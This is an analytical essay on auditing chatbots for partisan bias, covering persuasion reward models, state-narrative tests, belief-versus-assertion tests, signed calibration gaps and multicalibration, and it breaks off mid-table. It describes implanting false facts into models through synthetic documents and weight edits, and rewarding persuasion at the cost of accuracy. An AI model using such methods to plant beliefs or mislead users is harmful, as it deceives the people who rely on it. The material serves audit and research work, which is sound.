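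An earlier experiment included a disputed factual question, whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. In *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, He, Guo and colleagues (2023) tuned Llama 2 on 4.7 million tweets from American liberals and as many from conservatives, with an instruction that named the side. They compared the stances in the model's tweets with those in real ones. For conservatives, the mismatch on this question (a Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero means a perfect match) fell from 0.10 before tuning to 0.03 after it. This was a success by the study's standard, which was to reproduce what each side says. The researchers did not examine which side was right, or what probability the model would give to a laboratory leak if the instruction named no side.

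### Rewarding persuasion

Better evidence about accuracy comes from reward models built to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults took part, using 19 language models. In each conversation, a model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

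The team trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 of these conversations, to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn of a new conversation, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw the one with the highest predicted effect. On two open Llama models, this selection increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. For a small Llama model, the total effect on opinion rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat an unmodified version of GPT-4o. The gain for commercial models was smaller, at 0.63 points on average.

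Other changes reduced accuracy more. The most persuasive of eight prompting strategies was to instruct the model to supply facts and evidence. With this prompt, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, chatbots made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (about 6.6) were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% (about 0.9) were inaccurate.

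The false claims do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, persuasion correlated with the total number of claims, and the number of inaccurate claims did not help predict it further. A plausible explanation for the inaccuracy is that a chatbot pushed to produce more evidence runs out of good evidence. Training on persuasive material does not always reduce accuracy. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points, but did not make them significantly more persuasive.

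The reward model only selected among replies that the Llama model had already written and never changed the Llama model's weights, so the 2.22-point loss cannot come from a change in what the Llama model had learned about the world. An auditor who prompted the Llama model directly for the probability of each claim would have gotten the same answers as before. Full reinforcement learning does change the weights, so it could have deeper effects, but this experiment shows that a reward can make a chatbot's statements less accurate without changing its knowledge.

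Rewarding persuasion is also different from tuning to a fixed viewpoint. The issues were politically balanced, and the reward model favoured whatever moved people towards the assigned position, whether liberal or conservative, so we can't tell from the results whether tuning to one party's views would produce errors that help that party. A party or religious movement could fix the position and then reward persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that groups with little computing power could promote radical ideologies this way. Chatbots with a fixed side can persuade people. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris.

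The accuracy figures come from another language model, a version of GPT-4o with web search, which rated each claim from 0 to 100. The researchers counted ratings above 50 as accurate. On a sample of claims, these ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is good enough to compare average accuracy across large groups of conversations. It would be less reassuring for judging whether one party's claims were more accurate, because a small partisan bias in the ratings could produce the whole difference.

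### Playing a partisan

Giving a model a political persona can make its answers partisan without any training. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models took on political personas and rated how far they endorsed political messages. With a neutral persona, they did not strongly endorse messages that used persuasive techniques. With partisan personas, their ratings became much more polarised. Models with left-wing personas endorsed messages that used these techniques less than messages that didn't, while models with right-wing personas endorsed both almost equally.

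These ratings measure endorsement rather than accuracy, because a persona can endorse or reject a true message. But the model's weights were the same for every persona, so the ratings cannot all express one settled view. The paper cautions against reading them as stable political attitudes. If an auditor gave a chatbot a Republican persona and found that it overstated crime, the auditor would mainly learn what the chatbot predicts Republicans would say.

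### Testing for state narratives

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It found that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives figures for one of the models, DeepSeek V3.1.

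CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. The score is the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model's answers align with. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low cost open source AI models* describes a much smaller test, in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, used ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media.

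| Test | Models | What counts against the model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Aligning with misleading CCP talking points | 5% | 12% |
| CAISI, late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Aligning with CCP talking points | 7% | 26% |
| NewsGuard | Five Chinese chatbots | A wrong answer or an evasive one | 60% | 67% |

The American models in CAISI's first test scored 2–3%. CAISI warns against comparing its two sets of scores directly, because it had added questions and talking points. The gap between 5% and 60% in English is also weak evidence about the models, because NewsGuard chose claims it already knew to be false and counted a refusal to answer as a failure. A model that declined to discuss Taiwan would score badly without saying anything false.

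CAISI's answer key covers only the Chinese government's narratives. It could show that a model repeats those claims, but not that an American model is neutral, because nobody scored the models on Washington's talking points. The political setting was not neutral either, since the US commerce secretary introduced the DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". These problems don't make CAISI's individual verdicts wrong, but a symmetrical test would include misleading claims from several governments and have judges from different countries score the answers on all of them.

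The scores also can't separate tuning from other causes. Neither CAISI test compares a finished model with an untuned checkpoint, so a high score could come from preference training, from Chinese news in the pretraining data, or from both. CAISI also doesn't include this kind of test in every report. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the capabilities, security and safeguards of a newer Chinese model but has no section on state narratives.

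*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers hostility to the United States as well as Chinese propaganda. The study tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news, each asked in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. GPT-4o scored the 7,200 answers, and people also annotated some of them. The wider range of questions is an improvement, but one of the two models GPT-4o scored was also made by OpenAI.

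In CAISI's tests, the same model aligned with far more talking points in Chinese than in English. Weeber and colleagues, by contrast, found near-uniform shifts across five Western languages, though they note that Chinese might behave differently. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports a pattern similar to CAISI's from an audit of seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. The model evidently contained accurate information, since it produced it in English. Either it learned a different account in each language, or it learned one account but produces another in Russian.

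### What partisans say and what they believe

Political scientists have faced this problem with survey respondents. US unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988 under a Republican president. In a 1988 survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved since 1980, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats. The other Democrats may have been misinformed, or they may have known or suspected the truth and preferred an answer that did not flatter the president.

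In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) paid some people for correct answers to factual questions about politics. Payment reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 55% in the first experiment and about 60% in the second. In the second experiment, the researchers also paid another group for admitting that they didn't know, and the gap in that group was about 80% smaller than among unpaid people.

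Their model of a survey answer shows why both payments help. Suppose a Democrat thinks the pro-Democratic answer is correct with probability p. Giving that answer is worth p for honesty plus c for the pleasure of cheering for the party, while the other answer is worth 1 − p. The Democrat therefore gives the party's answer when c is at least 1 − 2p. Paying I for a correct answer multiplies the value of being right by 1 + I, which raises the threshold for c to (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

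If a Democrat thinks there is a 30% chance that poverty fell in the fictional state, the threshold is 0.4 without payment and 0.8 with a payment of I = 1. Someone with c = 0.6 would say that poverty fell when answering for free, but that it didn't when a correct answer earned money. For a Democrat who has no idea, p is 50% and the threshold is zero at any payment. This person will always give the party's answer, because the other answer is no more likely to earn the money. Paying for "don't know" gives such people a reason to stop guessing in their party's favour.

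People don't have to be paid to give less partisan answers to factual questions. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2013), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked Americans about economic conditions in two national surveys, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Some earned $1 or $2 for each correct answer. In the second survey, others read only a short message that said the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy would help the research. Both the payment and the message cut the differences between the parties' answers by about half.

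These experiments don't prove that everyone knew the right answers all along. Prior and colleagues point out that people with a reason to be accurate may search their memories for longer, or stop relying on the quick rule that things go badly under the other party. Some of the gap also remained, which suggests that some partisans believed what they said. Still, a pollster who treated the unpaid answers as sincere would have greatly overestimated how far the parties disagreed about facts.

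### An equivalent test for a model

A chatbot may likewise assert that poverty fell without relying on that claim anywhere else. Assertion means that a model produces a claim in answer to a particular question. Belief here means that the model uses the claim across different tasks and keeps to it under challenge, and it implies nothing about consciousness. The 73% in the earlier minimum-wage example measured how often a claim was asserted.

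The message about accuracy is the easiest test to borrow because it can be used directly as a prompt. An auditor could ask two copies of a model, one tuned on Democrats' choices and one on Republicans', the same factual questions with and without such a message. If the message removes most of the difference between their answers, the tuning has probably changed the answers they give more than the factual information they encode. The auditor should give the untuned checkpoint the same message, in case it makes every model's answers more cautious.

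A closer equivalent to payment would be to briefly train both copies with the reward that Damani and colleagues designed for accurate probabilities, using only non-political questions, and then see whether the political gap shrinks. If it shrinks quickly, that would suggest the original knowledge had survived the tuning, but it wouldn't prove it, because further training can also change what a model has learned.

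Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have developed more demanding tests. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and measured how deeply the models absorbed them. They tried three methods on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model: a convincing prompt, a direct edit to the weights, and training on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

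The researchers first gave the models tasks where the fact mattered but the question did not mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. In one prompt, they then told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another test, they had a second language model argue against the false fact for four turns.

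Both the prompted and the document-trained models used the false facts in related tasks. When challenged, the prompted models often abandoned the false facts, while the document-trained models mostly kept them and sometimes argued that the challenger should accept them. Longer reasoning made little difference to a document-trained Qwen model, even when it was instructed to look for contradictions. The direct edits performed poorly throughout.

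Running tests like these on the chatbot trained on the Democrats' choices could distinguish two cases that look identical when someone asks a plain question. The figures below are invented.

| Version of the chatbot | Probability that poverty fell | Probability after a challenge | Demand for food aid in a draft state budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned checkpoint | 40% | 40% | Steady |
| Tuned, with only its assertions changed | 80% | 42% | Steady |
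| Tuned, with its belief changed | 80% | 78% | Falling |

The same approach works for religious claims about the observable world. A chatbot tuned by a young-Earth church might say that the Earth is a few thousand years old, yet give a mining company survey advice based on rocks being hundreds of millions of years old. Slocum and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency with claims that contradict basic science. One model trained to treat a false law of gravity as true used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

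Most disputed political claims are less outlandish. "Poverty fell last year" contradicts a statistic rather than a law of nature, so it is more like the experiment's false recent events, such as a golfer's refusal to join a rival league, which document training implanted easily. The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for consistent differences between false facts and true ones. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones. They missed all the false facts about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about earlier events. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model's internal activity to reveal that a believable political claim it has learned is false.

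Slocum and colleagues did not test preference tuning, so it is unclear how deeply a partisan reward model would change a chatbot's beliefs. Right-tuned models still wrote left-leaning opinion pieces, which suggests a fairly shallow change, at least when the training consists of agreeing or disagreeing with single sentences. Training on longer answers that argue from false claims might have an effect closer to that of the invented documents. Slocum and colleagues also studied isolated facts, and say that larger systems of belief and values may behave differently.

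A calibration audit can more easily detect a change in what a chatbot believes than a change in what it says. A chatbot that has come to believe that poverty fell will give that claim too high a probability in many settings, and an auditor with an accurate answer key will find the error. But if the chatbot has only learned to tell people who ask about the minimum wage that poverty fell, it may give a sensible 40% when an auditor asks for a probability. It would still mislead those users, so the auditor also needs to check the claims it makes in ordinary conversation.

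## Testing calibration separately on each side of a dispute

A model can favour one party's claims and still look perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose it gives a probability of 60% to each of 200 claims. Half of them would help party A if true, and 50 of those 100 are true. The other half would hurt party A, and 70 of those are true. Overall, 120 of the 200 claims are true, or 60%, so the expected calibration error is zero. But the model overestimates the probability of the claims that help party A by 10 points and underestimates the probability of those that hurt it by 10 points, and these errors cancel when an auditor pools the claims.

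The signed calibration gap measures how much more a model overstates one side's case than the other's, so opposite errors don't cancel out. For each claim, the auditor subtracts the outcome (1 or 0, as in the Brier score) from the model's probability. The average over one side's claims is the model's overstatement of that side's case. The gap is the overstatement for party A minus the overstatement for party B, with claims that hurt A counted as B's. A model that overstates A's case by 10 points and understates B's by 10 therefore has a gap of 10 − (−10) = 20 points. A model that favoured B just as strongly would have a gap of −20, and one that overstated both parties' claims by 10 points would have a gap of zero.

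People's forecasts can be wrong in one direction too. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares political experts by how highly they rate American democracy. Those who rated it lowest gave bad events higher probabilities than their colleagues did, and their forecasts were only slightly better than chance.

### Calibration within many groups

Two groups may still be too few. A model could assign too high a probability to party A's claims about crime and too low a probability to its claims about tax, and these errors would cancel out across party A's hundred claims. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes a stricter standard called multicalibration, which applies to a list of groups that may overlap. Within each group, and at each probability the model uses, the share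 of true claims must match that probability to within a small tolerance. The model in the example fails because, of the claims it rates at 60%, 50% are true in one group and 70% in the other.

The paper that introduced multicalibration is about predictions for people. For example, a bank might give every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average repayment rate. The bank is then calibrated for the community, but it turns away members who would have repaid. Under multicalibration, the bank's predictions must also be calibrated for smaller groups that it could identify from its own records. In a political audit, claims could be grouped by the side they help, their topic, the language of the question, and whether they are forecasts or recorded facts.

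The auditor has to list the groups to test before seeing the outcomes. An auditor who searches the results afterwards will find some group on which the model did badly, perhaps claims about Ohio, and can't tell whether the model is poorly calibrated there or the outcomes were a fluke. Small groups also contain few claims. If an auditor splits 200 claims by two sides, five topics and four levels of probability, each cell has five claims on average. The signed gap is therefore a sensible headline figure, and the smaller groups suggest where to collect more claims.

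A model can give party A's false claims higher probabilities than party B's without being partisan, so a test that looks only at false claims can mislead. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the problem with weather forecasts. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts are calibrated, yet the mayor of city A can complain that the forecaster was much more pessimistic about A's sunny days than about B's, even though nobody could have told the sunny days from the rainy ones in advance. Likewise, if 80% of party A's claims are true and 20% of party B's are, a calibrated model that can't tell true claims from false ones within each party will give A's false claims a probability of 80% and B's 20%.

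Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that adjusting a predictor's outputs can make it multicalibrated without increasing its squared error. A developer whose model fails the stricter standard therefore can't defend the failure as necessary for accuracy.

### Choosing and labelling the claims

An auditor first sets a rule for choosing claims, such as using every yes-or-no question about national politics that a named forecasting site opens over six months. *Political Alignment of LLMs* proposes measuring models' bias from their forecasting errors, and one reader objected that anyone who benefits from a bias will resist the questions that would expose it. A fixed rule leaves such people less room to keep those questions out. Another objection concerned a question about inflation under the Trump administration, since the figures would come from that administration. Naming the source in advance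 makes clear how the question will be resolved, but the question then becomes what the government will report, which brings back the earlier problem with answer keys.

The rule should give both sides a similar mix of claims that something will happen and claims that it won't. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a tournament series in which AI systems compete with professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. A model that had no information and answered 50% every time would have overstated the chance that the events would happen by 17 points and understated the chance that they wouldn't by 17. If party A's claims all said that something would happen and party B's all said that it wouldn't, this model would have a signed gap of 34 points between the parties.

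Next, equal numbers of people from each party label which side each claim would help, before anyone knows the outcomes and without seeing the model's answers. "Unemployment will fall before the election" plainly helps the governing party. "The city will hire 500 more police officers" is less clear, because one party might see it as an achievement and the other as a waste. The auditor can leave out claims that the two groups label differently. Claims that both groups think help neither side can serve as controls.

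*Political Alignment of LLMs* proposes a method that needs no human labellers. It treats a forecaster's error on a question as the product of the question's political charge and the forecaster's bias, and estimates both from a long record of errors. Its author says that correcting for bias this way helped win a forecasting contest with a $250,000 prize. The signed gap is a simple version of this method that gives every claim a charge of +1 or −1. A model with a bias of 10 points then overstates party A's claims by 10, understates party B's by 10, and has a gap of 20. Estimated charges could account for claims that help a party only a little, but estimating them takes many resolved questions and many forecasters. Human labels are available from the start, and both parties can inspect them.

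### Asking for probabilities

The auditor then asks the model for the probability of each claim, in several wordings and in the negative. If the model gives 60% to "poverty will fall" and 55% to "poverty will not fall", the second answer implies a 45% chance that poverty will fall, so the auditor can average 60% and 45% and record 52.5%. The pair still counts as one claim, because the same event settles both.

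*Can AI Reason About Politics?* reports such contradictions in an AI agent that a political scientist built to bet on political events. Too often, the agent made mistakes like giving one candidate a 40% chance and the other 70% in a two-person race. It also gave the Republicans a 52.9% chance of winning both houses of Congress in 2026, on the grounds that the elections had already taken place and they had won. Putting the current date in the prompt and reminding the agent to use current information fixed most errors of this sort.

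The prompt should leave out betting odds, because a model can copy them. ForecastBench, an AI forecasting benchmark, supplies market prices with some of its questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found 442 forecasters who scored worse than the price they were given, and none who beat it after correction for the number of forecasters tested. Polls probably have a similar effect. In October 2026, Wheeler told ten chatbots to read polls and betting markets before predicting the American midterm elections, and all ten said that Democrats would win both chambers of Congress (*I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, 2026). Without that material, six said that Republicans would keep the Senate. This was an informal test for a political newsletter, and one election can't show whether the six had a partisan bias, but it suggests how much shared sources can hide differences between chatbots. An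 auditor who wants to test a chatbot as people use it can repeat the questions with web search switched on and report those results separately.

The auditor then waits for the election results, because a model tested on old elections may have learned the outcomes in training. *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) reports simulations in which language models generally favoured Democrats in closely fought states, except in 2016, when they favoured Donald Trump, probably because the training data included his victory. An auditor who tested only the 2016 election could have mistaken this effect of the training data for a lean towards the Republicans.

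Until outcomes are known, prediction markets could provide a benchmark. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied political betting markets spanning more than a century. The traders were unrepresentative of voters in every market, but their political preferences did not bias prices. A large signed difference between a model's probabilities and market prices would therefore be an early warning of miscalibration, although the market can also be wrong.

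### Separating partisan error from overconfidence

A signed gap shows that a model errs in one party's favour, but the gap might come from pretraining rather than viewpoint tuning. To check, the auditor puts the same questions to the untuned checkpoint and to a copy of it tuned to the opposite view. A copy tuned on preferences about non-political answers also helps, because preference training often makes models overconfident on all topics. The figures below are invented and assume that every model gives every claim a probability above 50%.

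| Version of the model | Overstatement of A's claims | Overstatement of B's claims | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned checkpoint | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Tuned on non-political preferences | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| Tuned to party A's view | +18 | −2 | +20 |
| Tuned to party B's view | −2 | +18 | −20 |

The three tuned copies each overstate claims by 8 points on average, compared with 2 for the checkpoint. This increase is general overconfidence. The partisan error is the difference in overstatement between the two sides, which changes direction when the preferences are reversed.

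General overconfidence can produce a signed gap if one side's claims are more likely to be true. Suppose 80% of party A's claims and 20% of party B's are true, and ordinary preference training leads a model to assign them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The model overstates A's claims by 10 points and understates B's by 10, so it has a gap of 20 points without favouring either party. Asking about the negations would not remove the gap, because a model that gives B's claim 10% will usually give its negation 90%, and the negation helps A.

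Comparing the tuned copies can separate the effect of the viewpoint from that of ordinary preference training. If the copy tuned to A assigns 95% and 5%, its gap is 30 points. If the copy tuned to B assigns 85% and 15%, its gap is 10 points. Both gaps favour A, but ordinary preference training had already produced a gap of 20 points, so tuning to A widened it by 10 and tuning to B narrowed it by 10. An auditor who had only the copy tuned to B would have concluded that it was biased towards A.

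The effects will rarely be so symmetrical. In Weeber and colleagues' work, for example, the right-tuned models moved further than the left-tuned ones. The auditor should therefore report each copy's change from the reference models separately instead of averaging the two.

These changes do not depend on the outcomes. For any one claim, the same outcome is subtracted from both models' probabilities, so the tuned model's overstatement minus the checkpoint's equals the tuned model's probability minus the checkpoint's. An auditor can therefore find out immediately, without an answer key, whether tuning moved a model's probabilities towards a party. As with lean, the auditor needs an answer key to tell whether the move was an error. If the checkpoint had a gap of −20 and the tuned model has a gap of zero, tuning moved the model 20 points towards party A and corrected a mistake.

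### How many claims the test needs

Chance alone will produce some gap between the two sides, even in a perfectly calibrated model. When claims have about an even chance of being true, the standard deviation of a single outcome is 50 percentage points. With 100 independent claims on each side, the standard error is 5 points for each side's average and about 7 for the difference between them.

By the usual convention, a test should wrongly report a gap in only 5% of audits of an unbiased model, and should detect a real gap 80% of the time (its "power"). This requires the real gap to be about 2.8 standard errors. If d is the gap as a fraction, the number of claims needed on each side is

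n = 2 × 2.8² × 0.25 / d² = 3.92 / d².

Detecting a 20-point gap takes about 100 claims per side, so the 200 claims in the opening example are just enough. A 10-point gap takes about 400 per side, and a 5-point gap nearly 1,600. Nearly certain claims require smaller samples because their outcomes vary less. If about 90% of each side's claims are true, about 140 per side are enough to detect a 10-point gap. An auditor who checks 20 groups at the 5% level should expect one false alarm, so testing many groups requires a stricter threshold and more claims per group.

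Measuring how far tuning shifted a model takes fewer claims than testing it against outcomes, because the randomness of the outcomes doesn't affect the measurement. If the shift varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 35 claims per side are enough to detect a 10-point change in the gap between the sides. A developer could measure the shift after every stage of training and run the slower test against outcomes only on the finished model.

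### Why one election counts for so little

These numbers all assume that the claims are independent, but claims about one election are not. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Democrats were on track to win the national House vote by roughly 13 points in the November 2026 midterms, compared with 8.9 in a leading average of the final polls. AllSides' *What the Polls Missed about the Midterms* (2026) lists eight states whose Senate seats went to the Democrats, including Texas, Kansas and Mississippi, and says that very few people predicted this. A model that relied on the polls would probably have underestimated Democrats in one race after another. In 2020 the polls missed by a similar margin in the other direction, so the same model could have looked biased towards Democrats that year.

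If the outcomes of n claims have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the claims contain about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred claims about one election are worth fewer than five independent claims, and adding more can't raise that above 1/0.2, or five. A hundred claims split evenly among 20 unrelated events are worth about 56 if the correlation within each event is also 0.2.

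Subtracting one side's calibration error from the other's increases the noise from correlated outcomes, because a surprise that makes party A's claims come true also makes party B's fail. Suppose an auditor has 100 claims per side about one election, and outcomes have a correlation of 0.2 within each side and −0.2 between sides. The standard error of the signed gap between the two sides' errors is then about 45 percentage points, compared with 7 for independent claims, so a perfectly calibrated model could easily show a gap of 40 points.

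A single election can also make a partisan forecaster look skilful. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) ranks forecasters by their Brier scores for control of each chamber. Silver Bulletin, which gave Democrats an 82% chance of winning the Senate, came first for that chamber, and *The Economist*, which gave them about even odds, did much worse. Because the Democrats won, the Senate ranking follows how high a chance each forecaster gave them. Someone who always gave Democrats 99% would have beaten them all. An audit needs elections from several years and countries, along with questions on court rulings, budgets and official statistics. The FutureEval organisers gave some related questions lower weights to allow for shared outcomes, and an auditor could do the same.

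### An audit of each training stage

The best template for this method is a study of a different bias. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tested whether language models doubt a claim more when the person posting it has a lower-status job. The main study concerns the poster's job rather than party, and who makes a claim rather than whom it helps. But AlDahoul and Zaki also had to attribute a small bias to a particular stage of training.

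The researchers attached invented profiles to claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated true or false. In the most controlled version, four copies of a profile differed only in the job, such as line cook or accountant. The researchers compared the probability that the model gave to the answer "False" across jobs. They repeated this with pretrained and finished versions of six model families. For some families, they also tested the versions saved after fine-tuning on example chats and after DPO.

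Only one training recipe, an open one called Tülu 3, made models doubt the lower-status posters more. The effect was less than one percentage point, but it appeared again on new claims. The researchers could attribute it to the recipe because two of the models came from the same pretrained Llama model, and the one tuned with Tülu 3 developed the bias while the one tuned by Meta did not.

OLMo 2, another model built largely with that recipe, was slightly lenient towards lower-status posters after pretraining. Fine-tuning on example chats then made it slightly suspicious of them, before any preference training. An auditor who compared only the pretrained and finished versions might have blamed the preference data for the change. For viewpoint tuning, the best untuned checkpoint to compare against is therefore the one saved immediately before preference training.

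AlDahoul and Zaki report three mistakes that misled them earlier in the project. One was rescaling the original bias before measuring how much it had changed. Training had made the models better at telling true claims from false ones, so the researchers multiplied the original bias by the same factor. Suppose that in a political audit the checkpoint and the tuned model both have a signed gap of −4 points, and the tuned model is 2.5 times better at separating true claims from false. Rescaling changes the checkpoint's gap to −10, so the tuned model seems to have moved 6 points towards party A, though its gap has not changed. The researchers recommend using the raw change as the main result.

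They also found that training alters a model's reactions to meaningless details. The profiles included a favourite colour, a star sign, a season and a pet, each with four possible values. Training changed one model's reaction to a favourite-colour emoji as much as its reaction to jobs. The researchers therefore split each detail's values into two pairs in all three possible ways, which gave 12 meaningless comparisons, and measured how much these changed during training. They counted an effect of jobs only if it clearly exceeded those changes. A political auditor could do the same by splitting the neutral claims into two arbitrary groups, for example by whether they mention a month, and calculating the signed gap between the groups.

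The third mistake was to trust models that could not do the task. Of the 11 models the researchers tried, five failed basic checks. Some barely distinguished true claims from false ones, and one put almost no probability on the words "True" and "False" after training. Models that failed in these ways still produced results that looked like findings. The researchers required every model to pass a positive control, in which it had to doubt a poster more if two of that person's earlier posts had been rated false. The equivalent for a political audit is to instruct a copy of the model to favour one party. If the audit can't find a signed gap in that copy, failing to find one in the original is little evidence that none exists.

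AlDahoul and Zaki tested party labels in a secondary experiment with 552 politically neutral claims. Training made two models rate posts from a "Proud Republican" as less likely to be true, relative to posts from a "Proud Democrat", and shifted a third model in the opposite direction. The larger of the two shifts against Republicans was between two and three percentage points for claims the model rated about equally likely to be true or false. Because the claims favoured neither party, these shifts reflect the speaker's party, and a model could show them without any signed gap.

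### How well AI systems forecast, and for whom

An audit based on forecasts works best with a model that forecasts well, because ignorance can look like bias, as it did for the model that answered 50% every time. By late 2026 the best systems forecast nearly as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. A year earlier the professionals had led by about 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A 20-point deficit therefore means that the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point deficit means about 0.3% less. Individual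 professionals still took the top four places in the combined ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using the institute's own benchmark.

These scores average over all kinds of questions, so they can't rule out errors that favour one party. Studies that separate the parties are rarer and less direct. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favourably Americans viewed the candidates during the 2024 presidential election. Polls showed people about evenly divided on Kamala Harris, but many models predicted that 60% to 80% or more viewed her favourably. Their errors on Trump were smaller, at 5 to 10%, and whether they overestimated or underestimated his favourability depended on which poll the researchers used.

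That resembles a signed gap in the Democrats' favour, but the paper cautions against attributing it to ideology. The models may have had less information about Harris, and a model that overstates a candidate's popularity in polls may still judge correctly whether the candidate will win. The study also does not compare the models with untuned checkpoints.

Another approach is to give a model the same evidence under different labels. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) recorded AI agents' beliefs about topics in medicine, elections and geopolitics, then asked the agents to analyse the same numbers in different framings. The framing changed how some agents worked and what they concluded. An auditor could similarly present a polling table twice with the parties' names swapped. Different answers could be reasonable, since someone who knows that a state usually votes Republican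 should be more cautious about a surprising Democratic lead. Recording the model's beliefs beforehand helps to distinguish this caution from a tendency to explain away unwelcome numbers.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a public source of forecasts for a direct test. It lists probabilities from three AI forecasting systems on political events, next to those of experts and the Metaculus community. It keeps resolved and cancelled questions on display, so poor forecasts stay visible, and it adjusts the experts' forecasts for their known pessimism. People from both parties could label those questions by the side each outcome would help, and an auditor could calculate a signed gap for each system as the questions resolve. A system that did well could still slant its ordinary answers, which contain no probabilities to score.

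## How a partisan model can pass a calibration test

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot about 100 claims that would hurt party A if true. Fifty are 90% likely and fifty are 10% likely. If the chatbot gives each claim a 50% probability, it is perfectly calibrated on them, because about 50 will turn out to be true. The claims also add nothing to the signed calibration gap, because the chatbot doesn't understate their likelihood on average. If the same chatbot can tell true claims from false ones when they help party A, a voter can use it to judge the party's boasts but not the accusations against it.

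### Vagueness about one side

Two equally well-calibrated models can have different Brier scores. A model that gives a claim 50% scores 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. An informed model that gives the likely claims 90% and the unlikely ones 10% scores 0.01 on nine claims in ten and 0.81 on the tenth, for an average of 0.09.

The difference comes from resolution, which measures how well a model's probabilities separate true claims from false ones. To calculate it, we group the claims by stated probability. Let p be the stated probability in a group, q the share of that group's claims that are true, and m the share of all the claims that are true. Within a group, a share q of the claims score (1 − p)² and the rest score p², so the group's average is

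q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Averaged over the groups, with weights for their size, q(1 − q) equals m(1 − m) minus the average of (q − m)². This gives

Brier score = average of (p − q)² − average of (q − m)² + m(1 − m).

The average of (p − q)² measures miscalibration, and the average of (q − m)² is the resolution, which improves the score. The remainder, m(1 − m), is called uncertainty. A model would get this score if it assigned every claim the same probability, equal to the overall share of true claims. *Calibration in Context* (2026) describes such a forecast as calibrated but unable to discriminate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the formula to Murphy, who published it in 1973. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation above.

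| Model | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
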